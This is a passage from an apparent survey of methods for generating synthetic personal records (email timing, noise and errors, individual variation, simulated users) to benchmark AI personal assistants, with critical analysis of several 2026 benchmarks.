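Knowing why people's activity is bursty helps in choosing a timing model, but researchers sharply disputed the cause in the 2000s. *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* (Barabási, 2005) attributed it to how people prioritize tasks. In its data on several thousand email users, the gaps between a typical user's sent emails followed a power law with an exponent near 1. In Barabási's model, a person keeps a short list of tasks with random priorities, always does the most urgent one, and then replaces it with a new task. An urgent new task gets done at once, while a trivial one waits until everything above it is done, which can take a very long time. Simulated waiting times had the same exponent as the emails, even with only two tasks on the list. When the simulated person picked tasks at random, the waiting times became exponential.

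In *A Poissonian explanation for heavy tails in e-mail communication*, Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues (2009) replied that this result can arise without priorities. In their model, the chance that someone sits down to write email varies with the hour and the day of the week, and a random number of further emails follow the first in quick succession. They tested the model on 83 days of records from 394 active accounts at a European university. At the 5% significance level, they could reject a power law with an exponent of 1 for 344 of the accounts, but their own model for only one. A 5% test should reject even a true model for about 20 of 394 accounts, so the model may be flexible enough to fit nearly anything. Still, *Poissonian bursts in e-mail correspondence* (2009) found that it also reproduces correlations in email timing that the distribution of gaps doesn't capture.

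Malmgren and colleagues describe the heavy tails as a consequence of daily and weekly cycles, but their model also needs the writing sessions. Phone records suggest that cycles alone are not enough. In *Circadian pattern and burstiness in mobile phone communication* (2011), Jo, Karsai and colleagues took 119 days of calls by 5.2 million people, stretched the busy hours and compressed the quiet ones until the average rate of calls was flat, then measured the gaps again. Removing the daily and weekly cycles this way lowered *B* from 0.469 to 0.254 for one person with 3,197 calls, but only from 0.202 to 0.174 for another with 200. The smaller drop fits the arithmetic for Gwen's phone, since nights hardly stand out when someone makes fewer than two calls a day. *Universal features of correlated bursty behaviour* (2011) likewise found that most of the clustering in mobile calls remained after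 removing daily cycles. These cycles seem to account for a good part of the burstiness of busy people, but something like sessions or priorities has to explain the rest.

The phone records also put the language model's score in perspective:

| Events | *B* | Standard deviation of gaps divided by mean |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson process | 0 | 1 |
| AI use as timed by a language model | 0.166 | 1.4 |
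| Calls, person with 200 in 119 days | 0.202 | 1.5 |
| Calls, person with 3,197 in 119 days | 0.469 | 2.8 |
| AI use by the ProAgentBench volunteers | 0.787 | 8.4 |
| Edits by one Wikipedia editor | 0.914 | 22 |

The average *B* for the 6,397 people who made exactly 200 calls was about 0.20, and some callers had negative values, so a score of 0.166 isn't inhuman in itself. It is low for people doing what those volunteers were doing, if the numbers of interactions were comparable. The statistical test in ProAgentBench doesn't settle much about causes either, because Tang and colleagues compared a power law with an exponential, the constant-rate model that both sides of the old dispute had already rejected. A more useful test would compare the power law with a model that combines daily rhythms and sessions.

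The choice between these explanations matters for a test corpus. If people work by priority, a delay is evidence of how important they think a message is. When Gwen leaves a supplier's email for three weeks, she probably doesn't think it matters. In the model of Malmgren and colleagues, timing doesn't depend on content. A generator built that way could produce realistic timestamps, but an agent would learn nothing from how long anyone took to reply.

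### Records that set off other records

Kaviani, Ozdarendeli and colleagues (2026) built a generator with a daily rhythm in which events can trigger one another. They needed years of personal records to test *Opal*, an encrypted memory system for AI assistants. One simulated year contains about 184,000 artifacts, including 49,000 emails, 121,000 messages and 742 meetings.

The generator starts from an invented person with a network of contacts, as PersonaBench does. A fixed schedule divides her time into life states such as asleep, commuting, focused work and weekend. A random process then sets the times of events in each of six channels: email, messages, meetings, documents, search queries and "ambient" records of spoken conversation. Next, a planner assigns participants and a topic to each event and links some events into longer storylines. A language model writes the text last, so it cannot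 smooth out the timing.

The random process is a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. Its central quantity is the intensity, the rate at which new records are arriving at a given moment. With *k* for the channel of an earlier event and *m* for the channel in question, it is:

λₘ(t) = 1[γₘ(t) > 0] × ( γₘ(t) μₘ + Σᵢ α(kᵢ→m) βₘ e^(−βₘ(t − tᵢ)) )

- λₘ(t) is the intensity in channel *m* at time *t*, for example emails per minute.
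- μₘ is the baseline rate, for records that no earlier event set off.
- γₘ(t) is the life-state multiplier. It halves the baseline rate of messages during focused work, for instance, and is zero for meetings during sleep.
- 1[γₘ(t) > 0] is a switch that equals 1 when the multiplier is above zero and 0 otherwise, so that an evening email can't trigger a meeting at 3 a.m.
- Σᵢ adds up the influence of every earlier event *i*, which took place at time tᵢ in channel kᵢ.
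- α(kᵢ→m) is the average number of records in channel *m* that one event in channel kᵢ directly sets off.
- βₘ determines how fast that influence fades, and *e* is the constant 2.718.

Kaviani and colleagues set α to 0.40 for email triggered by email, so 100 spontaneous emails set off 40 more on average, those 40 set off 16, and so on. The total per spontaneous email, including the original, is 1/(1 − 0.40), or about 1.67, leaving aside the emails that meetings and messages trigger. α has to stay below 1, or the chains would never die out. For messages, α is 0.54, which gives about 2.2 messages per spontaneous one. Documents, searches and ambient conversations can't trigger anything, so no email in this corpus is sent in response to a new document.

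The influence of an email halves every 47 minutes, so βₘ is about 0.015 per minute. An email therefore initially raises the rate of further emails by 0.40 × 0.015 per minute, or about 0.35 an hour. This is only about 6% of the average rate of 5.6 an hour (49,000 emails a year). Triggered emails are common in this corpus, but they are spread too thinly over the following hours to form tight clusters like Gwen's. Most of the burstiness in the email channel probably comes from the life states. Kaviani and colleagues plot dense weekly bursts of email and messages but don't report *B*, although it is easy to compute.

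The generator is also more likely to base test questions on recent records. A record's weight drops quickly over the first days and slowly after that, so a record from today is about 24 times as likely to be chosen as one from a month ago. The shape of this decline is based on a study of how people search their own files, in which 21.9% of the items they opened were less than a week old and 45.9% were less than a month old.

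### Where the numbers come from

Kaviani and colleagues cite a published finding for nearly every setting, which is more than most builders of synthetic corpora do. Readers can therefore see how much the context each number came from differs from the one it is used in.

| Setting in the generator | Published finding behind it |
|---|---|
| One email triggers 0.40 more | People in one organisation's email network replied to 45.6% of messages |
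| Influence of an email halves in 47 minutes | Replies took a median of 47 minutes and a mean of 1,157 |
| 60% of emails are noise | About half of corporate emails contain no task |
| 70% of documents are noise | 68% of company data is never used after its creation |
| About 85 personal messages a day | 41.5 a day in a 2011 survey, adjusted upwards |
| 245 work messages a day | Workers receive 153 a day on Microsoft Teams; other workers send 92 a day on Slack |
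| Email, search and messages at 60% of the usual rate while commuting | About 60% of commuters read or write on their phones |
| 8 spoken conversations a day | 7.4 social interactions of ten minutes or more, in a study from 1977 |

Some of these borrowings are sensible, but others change what the number means. The commuting figure comes from a survey about texting while driving, and it measures the share of people who use a phone at all, not how much each of them writes. The figure for work messages adds the number that users of one company's product receive to the number that users of another's send, and assigns the total to one person. The resulting individual is an average of office workers, 1970s students, drivers and Slack users, and her records are unlikely to resemble any real person's.

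The shares of each type of noise need similar care. Kaviani and colleagues make 15% of noise emails newsletters and other bulk mail, 25% gossip, and 15% greetings and short notes. Because noise makes up 60% of all email in their data, gossip comes to 15% of the total, which matches the estimate for the Enron archive on which they base it. Bulk mail comes to 9%, although the study they cite found 3.4% at one institution. An email without a task also isn't always noise, because its relevance depends on the question.

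The 47-minute half-life causes the most trouble for timing. Kaviani and colleagues chose a curve with a single speed of decay for each channel because it is quick to compute and easy to interpret, and they acknowledge that it captures only one response timescale. Such a curve can match the median reply time or the mean, but not both. A curve with a median of 47 minutes has a mean of 68 minutes, but the real mean was 17 times as long because of replies that arrived late, after a weekend or a holiday. In the generator, the chance that an email triggers another more than a day later is less than one in a billion. An assistant tested on this corpus will hardly ever have to connect a reply with a question from last week, unless the planner links the two.

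Nobody has yet compared the output with real people's records, which Kaviani and colleagues leave to future work. Their experiments also don't show whether the timing affects scores. On a year of these records, search that filtered by person, date and project found the answer to 57.3% of questions, 13 percentage points more than search by meaning alone, but the researchers didn't repeat the test with the same records spaced evenly.

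A more realistic curve would still not produce Gwen's week. In a Hawkes process, activity leads to more activity, and the influence of earlier events fades during a long silence. But Gwen writes so many messages on Wednesday night because unanswered ones have piled up during her silence. Barabási's list of tasks is closer to this, because work she puts off stays on the list until she does it.

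## Clutter, errors and contradictions: adding noise to records

Gwen Tabor's records could have realistic timestamps and still lack errors such as a dead phone number for her accountant or a calendar that shows three wrong times for one meeting. A builder can add such errors by corrupting some of the clean records, and can take the correct answers from the originals. Several groups did this in 2026, and most found that agents did worse. How well these results apply to real inboxes depends on where the noise came from and which kinds the builders excluded.

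### A rule for spoiling clean records

Let x be the clean corpus together with the request the agent will receive, and x′ the noisy version of both. A noise model is then a probability distribution:

q(x′ | x, θ)

This is the chance of getting x′ from x with the settings θ. For Gwen, θ might hold two numbers: a 0.05 chance that the program duplicates any given contact, and a 0.1 chance that it leaves a cancelled meeting on the calendar. If she has 200 contacts, the program duplicates about ten of them, and a different ten on each run.

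Most builders add the condition that a(x′) = a(x), where a(x) is the correct answer given x and x′ is the noisy version. The answer key then stays valid, and the builders can attribute any failure to the agent. If the question is when Gwen is seeing her accountant, adding a hundred newsletters meets the condition, but deleting the text message that moved the meeting to Friday doesn't, because no other record mentions Friday.

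Noise can interfere with an agent's work in several ways:

| Kind of noise | Example from Gwen's phone | What a careful agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant items | Supplier offers, courier notices | Skip them |
| Duplicates | Two entries for "Paul Deane", one for "Paul Numbers" | Recognise one person |
| Outdated versions | Last year's payroll spreadsheet | Find the version she means |
| Contradictions between apps | Thursday in the calendar, Friday in a text | Decide which to believe |
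| Typing errors | "acocuntant" | Read past them |
| Missing or vague details | "Book the usual place for Friday" | Search her history, or ask her |

Typing errors and missing details can appear in the request as well as the records. Missing details are the hardest kind of noise to reconcile with the condition, because once enough are missing, the correct response is to ask a question.

### A simulated life with distractions in it

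*Claw-Anything* (2026), a test of always-on personal assistants, adds noise as things the invented person does. The program starts with a rough persona, such as a senior engineer on Saudi construction projects, and no records. In each round it draws a task event or a noise event, and a noise ratio sets how often it draws noise. A language model adapts the event to the persona and the existing records, then writes new app records, activity log entries and additions to the persona. At chosen rounds the program saves a copy of everything, and a model writes a request, a reference solution and a grader for that moment. In the 200 evaluation tasks, the agent can access an average of 108,000 words of app records and 84,000 words of logs.

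The noise events come from a library of routine actions, such as scanning the inbox, drafting an email and discarding it, or writing a note and deleting it. Some appear only in the logs, while others also leave something behind in an app, such as a deleted note, an abandoned draft or a cancelled to-do. This is an improvement on scattering junk through an inbox, because the log entry and the leftover draft come from the same event and so agree. The noise is still mild, since a discarded draft about something else may waste an agent's time but won't lead it to the wrong answer.

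The contradictions come from the task events. In one template, the calendar or an official status shows that everything is normal, but chat messages reveal a problem, and the agent has to find them before it acts. This closely resembles Gwen's Friday appointment. The template also varies which source is more trustworthy. A delivery rider should trust other riders over the platform's navigation about a closed road, while an executive should trust a secretary's confirmation over informal word. The template then supplies another source for checking the claim, so the agent can always resolve the contradiction.

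In May 2026, the best model tested, GPT-5.5, completed 34.5% of the tasks on a single attempt and 20% on all three attempts. Stronger models have come out since. In experiments that varied one setting at a time, success fell steadily as the noise ratio rose and markedly as the number of conflicts between apps rose. The paper plots these results without giving the values. Longer histories also lowered scores, so noise may hurt performance partly by giving the agent more to read.

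The model that writes the grader receives only noise-free information about the task, so the answer key comes from x, not x′. A strong agent checks each task by trying to carry out the reference solution among the noisy records. If it succeeds, the solution works, but the noise may still have created a second defensible answer. Only the human reviewers, who compare the request, the records and the grader, could catch that.

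### Real categories, hostile wording

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different group from the makers of PersonaTrace, took the types of noise in *AgentNoiseBench* from real use. They annotated large logs of people working with agents, counted what went wrong, and kept the problems that were both common and harmful. Five types concern the user's instructions, which can be ambiguous or contradictory, include irrelevant detail, drift off topic, or probe the limits of what the agent knows. The other five concern what tools return: failures, partial results, wrong results, misleading results and too much material. For a personal assistant, a partial result could be an inbox search that returns only half of the relevant messages.

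The logs supplied the categories but not the wording. A language model writes the noise, following a prompt θ that the researchers chose by solving this problem:

θ* = arg max L(A, G(x; θ)), provided that G(x; θ) is still solvable

- x is what the agent would normally receive, either an instruction or a tool's output.
- G(x; θ) is the noisy version that the language model writes.
- A is a strong reference agent, for which the paper gives o3 as an example.
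- L is the amount by which the noise lowers A's performance.

In Gwen's example, θ described how often things go wrong, but here it is the prompt that does the most damage. Choosing the worst prompt suits a stress test because it finds weaknesses that a random sample of noise would miss. But it can't predict performance in ordinary use, because Gwen's sister doesn't choose her words to confuse o3.

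In February 2026, Wang and colleagues applied this noise to existing tests of customer service, everyday errands and factual search. On average, the 24 models lost 20.8% of their accuracy. On the customer-service tasks, GPT-5.2's score fell from 81% to 72% with noisy instructions and to 61% with noisy tools.

The detailed results are less orderly than these averages suggest:

- On delivery tasks, noisy instructions often raised scores. The score of o3 went from 39% with clean instructions to 56% with redundant ones.
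- On retail tasks, ambiguous instructions hurt every listed model more than contradictory ones did, although the paper ranks contradiction as the most destructive kind of user noise.
- On airline tasks, the scores for instructions that probe the agent's limits are identical to the clean scores for all 16 models listed. Either this noise had no effect at all or the table contains a mistake.

The overall drop is large enough to survive these oddities, but the ranking of one kind of noise against another may not be.

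### Clutter that costs little

Some noise hardly affects scores. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a simulated phone belonging to one of four invented people: a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother. The agent has to infer the owner's preferences from a log of past activity. According to the appendix, a language model wrote these "user logs" from the owners' hidden profiles, and people then reviewed them. The entries read like an observer's notes. In one, the researcher buys lunch in a campus cafeteria and confirms that the dish contains no peanut oil, which a phone would not log.

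Chen and colleagues compared clean and noisy logs on three small models in April 2026. The clean logs contain only entries that reveal a preference or a routine. The noisy logs add about 25% more entries, such as entertainment, accidental taps, advertisements and scam messages. Noise therefore makes up about a fifth of the total, a much smaller share than in Kaviani and colleagues' corpus. The table gives success rates on the tasks that depend on knowing the owner.

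| What the model read | Model | Clean log | Noisy log | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | MAI-UI-8B | 11.1% | 13.6% | +2.5 |
| Whole log | Qwen3-VL-8B | 13.6% | 17.2% | +3.6 |
| Whole log | UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 15.6% | 20.3% | +4.7 |
| Retrieved extracts | MAI-UI-8B | 12.3% | 9.3% | −3.0 |
| Retrieved extracts | Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.4% | 19.8% | −0.6 |
| Retrieved extracts | UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 13.7% | 19.6% | +5.9 |

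Scores were higher with noise in four of the six comparisons, including all three in which the model read the whole log. Scam messages are unlikely to help a model with a task such as ordering lunch, and with about 150 tasks and success rates near 15%, chance alone can easily move a score by three or four points. This amount of noise probably made no measurable difference to models that were already failing most of the tasks. The main results, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 led with 60.4% across all tasks, use only the noisy logs, so they don't show whether noise hurts stronger models.

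The content of the noise seems to matter more than the amount. In *PROEVENT* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026), an agent reads a user's chats and keeps a timetable up to date by adding, changing and deleting events. To create the test data, a program first decides how each event will change, for example that a hike moves from ten o'clock to five and then loses a participant. A language model then writes a chat to match, and the program adds noise: stray messages, entire irrelevant chats and extra events in the timetable. The noise includes off-topic talk, other people's plans and failed attempts to arrange something.

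Li and colleagues compared the effects of off-topic talk, other people's plans and failed plans on 300 cases. Off-topic talk had a negligible effect. Other people's plans caused the agents to miss changes they should have made, and failed plans caused them to make changes they shouldn't have. Both resemble what the agent is looking for, unlike a joke about the weather. By the same logic, Gwen's inbox could hold a thousand newsletters and still be easy to search for her appointment with the accountant, but a few messages about her sister's accountant would make the search much harder.

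In the full test, published in July 2026, GPT-5.1 got the whole timetable right in 26.7% of cases and people in 90.5%. Because people could usually recover the right timetable from the noisy chats, the noise seems to have left the answers mostly intact.

### Plausible one message at a time

Builders have tried to show directly that their noise is realistic. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models*, generated over 10,000 conversations between invented users and a chatbot, and had a separate model spoil some of the users' messages. Its noise comes in three layers:

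1. The first layer changes only the surface, with typing errors, odd punctuation or a casual tone.
2. The second removes or blurs information. A budget disappears, for instance, or a precise request becomes "like last time".
3. The third makes the intention itself unclear, by running several requests together or having the user change her mind halfway through.

The layers are useful because they affect the correct response differently. A typing error doesn't change it. The phrase "like last time" also leaves it unchanged, but only if the records show what happened last time. When a request contradicts itself, the only correct response may be to ask a question.

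Human raters gave the noise an average of 4.94 out of 5 for plausibility, and never less than 4. This is good evidence that individual messages look natural. But someone who reads one misspelled message can't tell whether the same user would misspell every second message or one in fifty, or whether somebody who types carelessly would also leave out budgets. Ma and colleagues set the overall strength of the noise separately for first requests and later feedback, and high ratings for single messages don't show that either setting is right.

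Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare single messages from their synthetic chats with single messages from two collections of human dialogue, and it struggled to tell which was real. They had matched the messages for length and punctuation. This made the comparison a fair test of wording but removed two of the easiest ways to tell synthetic text from real.

In a second, more informative check, Li and colleagues rewrote the chats in 50 cases by hand, keeping the intention of each message. The rewriting changed a model's output in 6 cases, while running the original chats again changed it in 8. Model-written wording therefore doesn't seem to distort results, at least for this task, which counts in favour of synthetic data. But the rewritten chats still followed the sequence of messages that the program had planned. Li and colleagues concede that their chats are structured and repetitive, and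 that all the negotiation about an event takes place in a single chat. Gwen's meeting, by contrast, began in her calendar and ended in a text from a number saved under another name.

Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *WINSYN*, took more care than the others to protect the answers. Their program generates the email of an office project lasting several months, with 22 to 25 employees and between 127 and 181 emails. It settles the questions and answers before it writes any email, then adds three kinds of distractor:

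- routine notices, such as out-of-office replies and IT maintenance
- messages about another team's project with a similar name, such as "Dashboard 2.0" alongside "Reporting Dashboard"
- correction chains, in which someone gets a fact wrong and a later message puts it right.

The program adds routine notices automatically. Before it adds the other two types to the corpus, a language model checks that no answer would change. This applies the condition a(x′) = a(x) about as directly as anyone has. The drawback is that every mistake in a correction chain gets a correction, and every correction is true, whereas Gwen never fixed her calendar. Sutradhar and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how closely their emails resemble real enterprise data and that all of their questions have answers.

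### Harder does not mean more realistic

Claw-Anything treats difficulty as evidence of realism. Scores fell as conflicts between apps increased, and the paper concludes that this result "further supports the realism of the environment". It draws similar conclusions from the effects of the noise ratio and of longer simulations.

The inference doesn't hold. Shuffling the sentences in every email would probably lower scores too, and nobody would mistake the result for a real inbox. A fall in scores supports realism only to the extent that realistic noise is more likely to cause one than unrealistic noise is. In terms of probability, the odds that the noise is realistic should change by this factor:

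P(scores fall | realistic noise) / P(scores fall | unrealistic noise)

Nearly any corruption lowers scores if it is heavy enough, so the denominator is close to 1 and the factor can't be much above 1. It may well be below 1, because the off-topic chatter in ProEvent is a fairly ordinary kind of clutter and barely affected the agents. *Claw-Anything* may still be realistic, but only a comparison with real records could provide evidence of that.

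The fall in scores shows how sensitive agents are to each kind of noise, which helps a builder decide what to measure in real data. For example, if conflicts between apps lower success sharply, the builder needs to know whether a real phone has two conflicts or twenty, but a rough estimate of off-topic chatter is enough if it makes no difference to success.

### When the records settle nothing

Most of these designs require, in some form, that noise not change the answer. AgentNoiseBench makes this a constraint on the noise, WinSyn checks each distractor for it, and Claw-Anything writes its grader from noise-free information. The requirement keeps scoring fair, but it also excludes every case in which noise has made the answer impossible to recover.

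Suppose Deane had phoned Gwen to move the meeting to Friday instead of texting her. Her phone would show three wrong times for the meeting and no record of the right one. A good assistant would tell her that the entries conflict and suggest asking him. A noise model that has to preserve the answer can't produce this situation, although anyone who makes arrangements by phone will have been in a similar one.

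If u is the share of real requests that the records can't settle, an agent's success rate on real data is

(1 − u) × s₁ + u × s₀

where s₁ is its success rate when the records contain the answer and s₀ its success rate when they don't. A test that keeps only answerable questions measures s₁. As an invented example, let u be 15%, s₁ 80% and s₀ 30%. The test reports 80%, but the agent handles only 72.5% of real requests correctly. A second agent with the same s₁ and an s₀ of 90% would manage 81.5%, and the test couldn't tell the two apart. Such differences do occur, as the trial by Selvam and Ghosh showed when it cut customers' histories short.

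KnowU-Bench is a partial exception among the tests described here, because some of its tasks require the agent to ask questions. In one, the owner wants to remove the clothes she doesn't like from her shopping cart, but the log contains too little about her taste to identify them. A language model plays the owner and answers the agent's questions from her hidden profile. When Chen and colleagues sorted Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on personalised tasks, two thirds came from not asking enough and about 2% from misreading a preference. Tests with only answerable questions hardly measure whether an agent asks enough.

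A builder could drop the condition and still have an answer key. Because the clean records still exist, a program can delete Deane's text, check that no other record mentions Friday, and change the correct response from "Friday at 9:30" to "the records conflict, so ask". This takes more work than preserving the answer, because someone has to decide what the remaining records support. It is easiest when the builder knows which records contain each fact, as when a program generates the records from events.

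### One cause, many errors

The simplest noise model treats each record separately. If the corpus contains records x₁, x₂ and so on, the probability of the whole noisy version is the product of the probabilities for the individual records:

q(x′ | x, θ) = Πᵢ q(x′ᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

With a 5% chance of duplication, this gives Gwen about ten duplicates among her 200 contacts, and usually between 4 and 16. Real duplicates tend to arrive together. Someone moves to a new phone, the old contacts come across from two accounts, and every contact appears twice. If 5% of people have had such a migration, the average number of duplicates is still ten per person, but nobody has ten. Most people have none, and one in twenty has 200. The model needs a cause, c, that affects many records at once:

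q(x′ | x, θ) = Σ_c P(c | θ) Πᵢ q(x′ᵢ | xᵢ, c)

The program first picks a cause at random, such as "migrated badly" or "never migrated", and then uses it to set what happens to each contact. Other causes work the same way. A wrong time-zone setting moves a whole week of appointments by an hour, and a forgotten mail filter hides everything the accountant has sent since January.

Independent errors can make a test harder or easier than real data. An agent that notices the migration can merge 200 contacts by one rule, whereas ten unrelated duplicates each need a separate decision. But independent errors also make it easier to find the right answer by comparing records. Suppose a date appears in three records, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, at least two of the records are wrong only 2.8% of the time, so an agent that goes with the majority will nearly always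 be right. If all three records were copied from one booking form, they are all wrong together 10% of the time, and taking the majority doesn't help. An agent could learn from a noisy synthetic corpus that agreement between records is strong evidence, and then trust Gwen's calendar because her tablet and her laptop show the same thing.

Random corruption of this kind is older than language models. Researchers in record linkage, who work out which entries in different databases refer to the same person, have long needed test data they could share. Programs such as Febrl and GeCo make imperfect copies of clean personal records, for instance by misspelling names or leaving fields blank, at rates the user sets. These copies are suitable for testing whether two entries match, but a personal-data corpus also has to represent how errors in the calendar, contacts and inbox relate to one another.

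Claw-Anything partly does this, since one noise event can leave matching traces in a log and an app. But each event is a small action drawn separately from a library, and none of the published examples resembles a failed migration that affects everything the person owns.

### What it would take to set θ

To choose θ from evidence, a builder would have to compare real records with the clean records behind them, and the clean ones don't exist. Gwen's phone contains only x′. The probability of seeing it, given the settings, is a sum over every clean corpus that might lie behind it:

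p(x′ | θ) = Σₓ p(x) q(x′ | x, θ)

Here p(x) is the prior probability of those clean records. A phone's records can look messy because they contain errors or because the owner's life is complicated. Two entries for Paul Deane could be one accountant entered twice or a father and son at the same firm. x′ alone is not enough to tell which, so calibration requires the owner to go through her records and say which contacts are duplicates, which meetings took place, and which message she believed when two disagreed.

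Estimating error rates also requires more people than the number of records suggests. Ten thousand contacts from 50 phones contain only 50 histories of moving or not moving between phones, which is a small sample if those moves cause most duplicates. A generator also needs to know how rates vary between people. If half of all people leave 2% of their cancelled meetings on the calendar and the other half leave 38%, the average is 20%, and a generator that uses 20% for everyone will produce people who resemble neither group. Rates for different errors may also be correlated, since people who never tidy their calendars may not tidy their contacts.

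None of the six projects discussed here appears to have set its rates this way. AgentNoiseBench comes closest on types of noise, because its categories come from real logs. Kaviani and colleagues, who borrowed their figures, come closest on amounts. Even a modest study would help. If fifty volunteers each labelled a month of their own calendar, researchers could measure how often entries are wrong, whether a few people account for most of the errors, and how often the owners can no longer say what was agreed.

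## What makes one person's records unlike another's

People's records differ in how often they contain errors and in their idiosyncrasies, such as Gwen Tabor's private name for her accountant. An idiosyncrasy varies a lot between people but little within one person. A message that is short because Gwen was boarding a train doesn't count, because her other messages that day may be longer. Her habit of signing off with her name is stable, but it doesn't count either because many other people share it.

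### Variation between people and within one person

For anything measurable in every record, such as the number of words in a message, the variance splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = variance between people + average variance within a person

The variance between people is the variance of their personal averages. The variance within a person measures how much that person's records differ from the person's own average. In this invented example, Gwen, her sister Isobel and the accountant Paul Deane send three messages each, and each cell gives the length of one message in words.

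| | Gwen | Isobel | Deane | Overall average | Total variance | Between people | Within a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 3, 6, 9 | 15, 18, 21 | 27, 30, 33 | 18 | 102 | 96 | 6 |
| Synthetic | 3, 18, 33 | 6, 21, 27 | 9, 15, 30 | 18 | 102 | 0 | 102 |

Both rows contain the same nine numbers, so the synthetic corpus matches the real one in average, spread and every other statistic of the pooled messages. But it contains no distinct individuals, because everyone averages 18 words. An assistant reading the real messages could notice that a 30-word message from Gwen's account is out of character, but it couldn't do this with the synthetic messages because no length is out of character for anyone.

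*Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026) found that simulated people's states fluctuated too little over time, even though the direction of known psychological relations matched published research in 84.3% of cases.

Nobody seems to have estimated the two parts for whole inboxes, but there is a good estimate for survey answers. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) used data on about 2,000 people who had answered the same questions twice, roughly four weeks apart. They subtracted the average answer to each question and found that stable differences between people made up 61.2% of the remaining variance, while noise made up the other 38.8%. Only 6.4 percentage points of the stable part came from some people generally giving higher answers than others. The other 54.8 points were specific to a person and a question. If personal records resemble survey answers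 in this respect, most of what distinguishes Gwen will be particulars, such as writing "UT" for the Undertaker, rather than general traits such as brevity.

### Three weeks of messages between strangers

For *REALTALK*, Lee, Maharana and colleagues (2025) recruited ten Americans aged 18 to 25, mostly students, and had each of them chat with two of the others. The ten conversations average about 16,000 words. Eight lasted 21 days and two lasted 16. Participants had to send each partner at least 50 messages a day. The guidelines asked them to write casually, as if to a friend, to mention dates and places, and to share images from the web. The guidelines also allowed them to make things up.

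People therefore wrote the messages, but in an artificial setting, where the partners were meeting for the first time and had a quota to fill. Gwen and Isobel have had decades to invent names for people, so the collection probably understates how peculiar real messages between relatives or old friends are.

Even so, the conversations were untidy. They contain typing errors, slang and abbreviations such as "dunno". Participants took a median of 2.2 minutes to reply but a mean of 21 minutes, and one gap lasted almost 28 hours. They sent an average of 2.3 messages in a row, and once sent 68.

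Lee and colleagues compared these conversations with LoCoMo, a collection of similarly long chats in which language models wrote both sides. GPT-4o mini rated the empathy of each message from 0 to 6 and judged whether the writer was reflecting on their own feelings. Smaller models labelled each message's sentiment and assigned it one of eleven emotions. The researchers measured a speaker's emotional variety using entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the speaker's messages with a given emotion. Entropy is zero for someone who expresses only joy and about 3.5 for someone who expresses all eleven emotions equally often.

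The human speakers showed a wider variety of emotion and sentiment than the speakers the models invented, and they differed more from one another. The models showed far more empathy, even when the subject was unpleasant.

Each participant had two partners, so the data can also be used to roughly separate variation between people from variation within each person. Lee and colleagues published both sets of scores for six participants. The table gives their average empathy scores, with letters in place of names.

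| Participant | With one partner | With the other |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| B | 1.50 | 1.32 |
| C | 1.54 | 1.29 |
| D | 1.86 | 1.43 |
| E | 3.23 | 2.80 |
| F | 3.53 | 3.20 |

Differences between people account for about 97% of the variance in these twelve scores. The share is only about 54% for how often the same six people reflected on their own feelings. That figure is probably too high, because an average of two conversations per person still varies a lot by chance.

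Personality may not explain all of the 97% either. The participants chatted only within closed circles of three or four. E and F talked to each other, as did A, B and C. If a circle adopted a gushing or terse style, everyone in it would seem to have a stable personal trait.

People also adjust how they talk to suit the listener and the topic. Some participants talked in much the same way to both partners while others didn't, and the growth of intimacy depended most on the partner. In *PRISM-X* (2026), which studied conversations with chatbots, people's manner barely changed with the model but changed clearly with the type of conversation. For instance, they disclosed more about themselves when discussing values than in unguided chat. A generator that gave Gwen the same voice with her sister, her suppliers and her bank would miss this variation, even if the voice was distinctly hers.

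### Imitating one speaker

Lee and colleagues next tested whether a model could write a participant's next message. Showing it more of the earlier conversation didn't help. Fine-tuning it on the participant's chat with one partner, and then testing it on the chat with the other, did help with style:

| Comparison with the real message | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees on whether the writer reflects on his or her feelings | 62% | 77% |
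| Agrees on whether the writer asks a clarifying or follow-up question | 40% | 62% |
| Same emotion | 43% | 46% |
| Average error in empathy (0 to 6) | 1.80 | 1.24 |
| Overlap in wording (0 to 1) | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The researchers conclude that fine-tuning captures a speaker's style, but the results for individual participants suggest that much of the gain may have come mainly from making the model less effusive. In the circle of four that included E and F, whose messages were unusually empathetic, the average error in empathy was 1.22 before fine-tuning and 1.27 after it. For the other six participants, it fell from 2.19 to 1.22. A less effusive model would be a better imitation of any of those six. Checking this explanation would require training a model on one participant's messages and testing it on another's, and the researchers report no such comparison.

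The improvement in self-reflection is also less impressive than it looks, because no participant in the conversations with published scores reflected in more than 14% of messages. A model that never reflected would therefore have matched the real message at least 86% of the time.

A separate group of people wrote roughly 730 questions to test memory of these conversations. Given a whole conversation, GPT-4o correctly answered 52% of the questions that required combining several days, 74% of those about when things happened and 62% of those that also needed common sense. Given only a human-written list of key events, it scored 27%, 50% and 35%. Newer models would presumably do better, but the list left out information that no model could restore. An assistant that remembers Gwen only through summaries of important events is likely to lose "UT", which nobody would list as an event. Because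 the researchers didn't ask matching questions about real and synthetic conversations, these scores can't be used to determine whether real ones are harder to remember.

### Real customers in place of simulated ones

Many tests simulate the user as well as the records. In KnowU-Bench, for example, a language model plays the phone's owner. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked how well such simulations match people, using 165 tasks from tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. In tau-bench, a language model normally plays the customer, following written instructions about what the customer wants. They gave the same instructions to 451 people, with three conversations per task, and compared the results with those of 31 simulators. The agent in the main comparison was always GPT-5.2.

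They compared behaviour on four dimensions. The simulators in the table are examples, not averages.

| Dimension | Example measure | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Turns of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Communication style | Turns with a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
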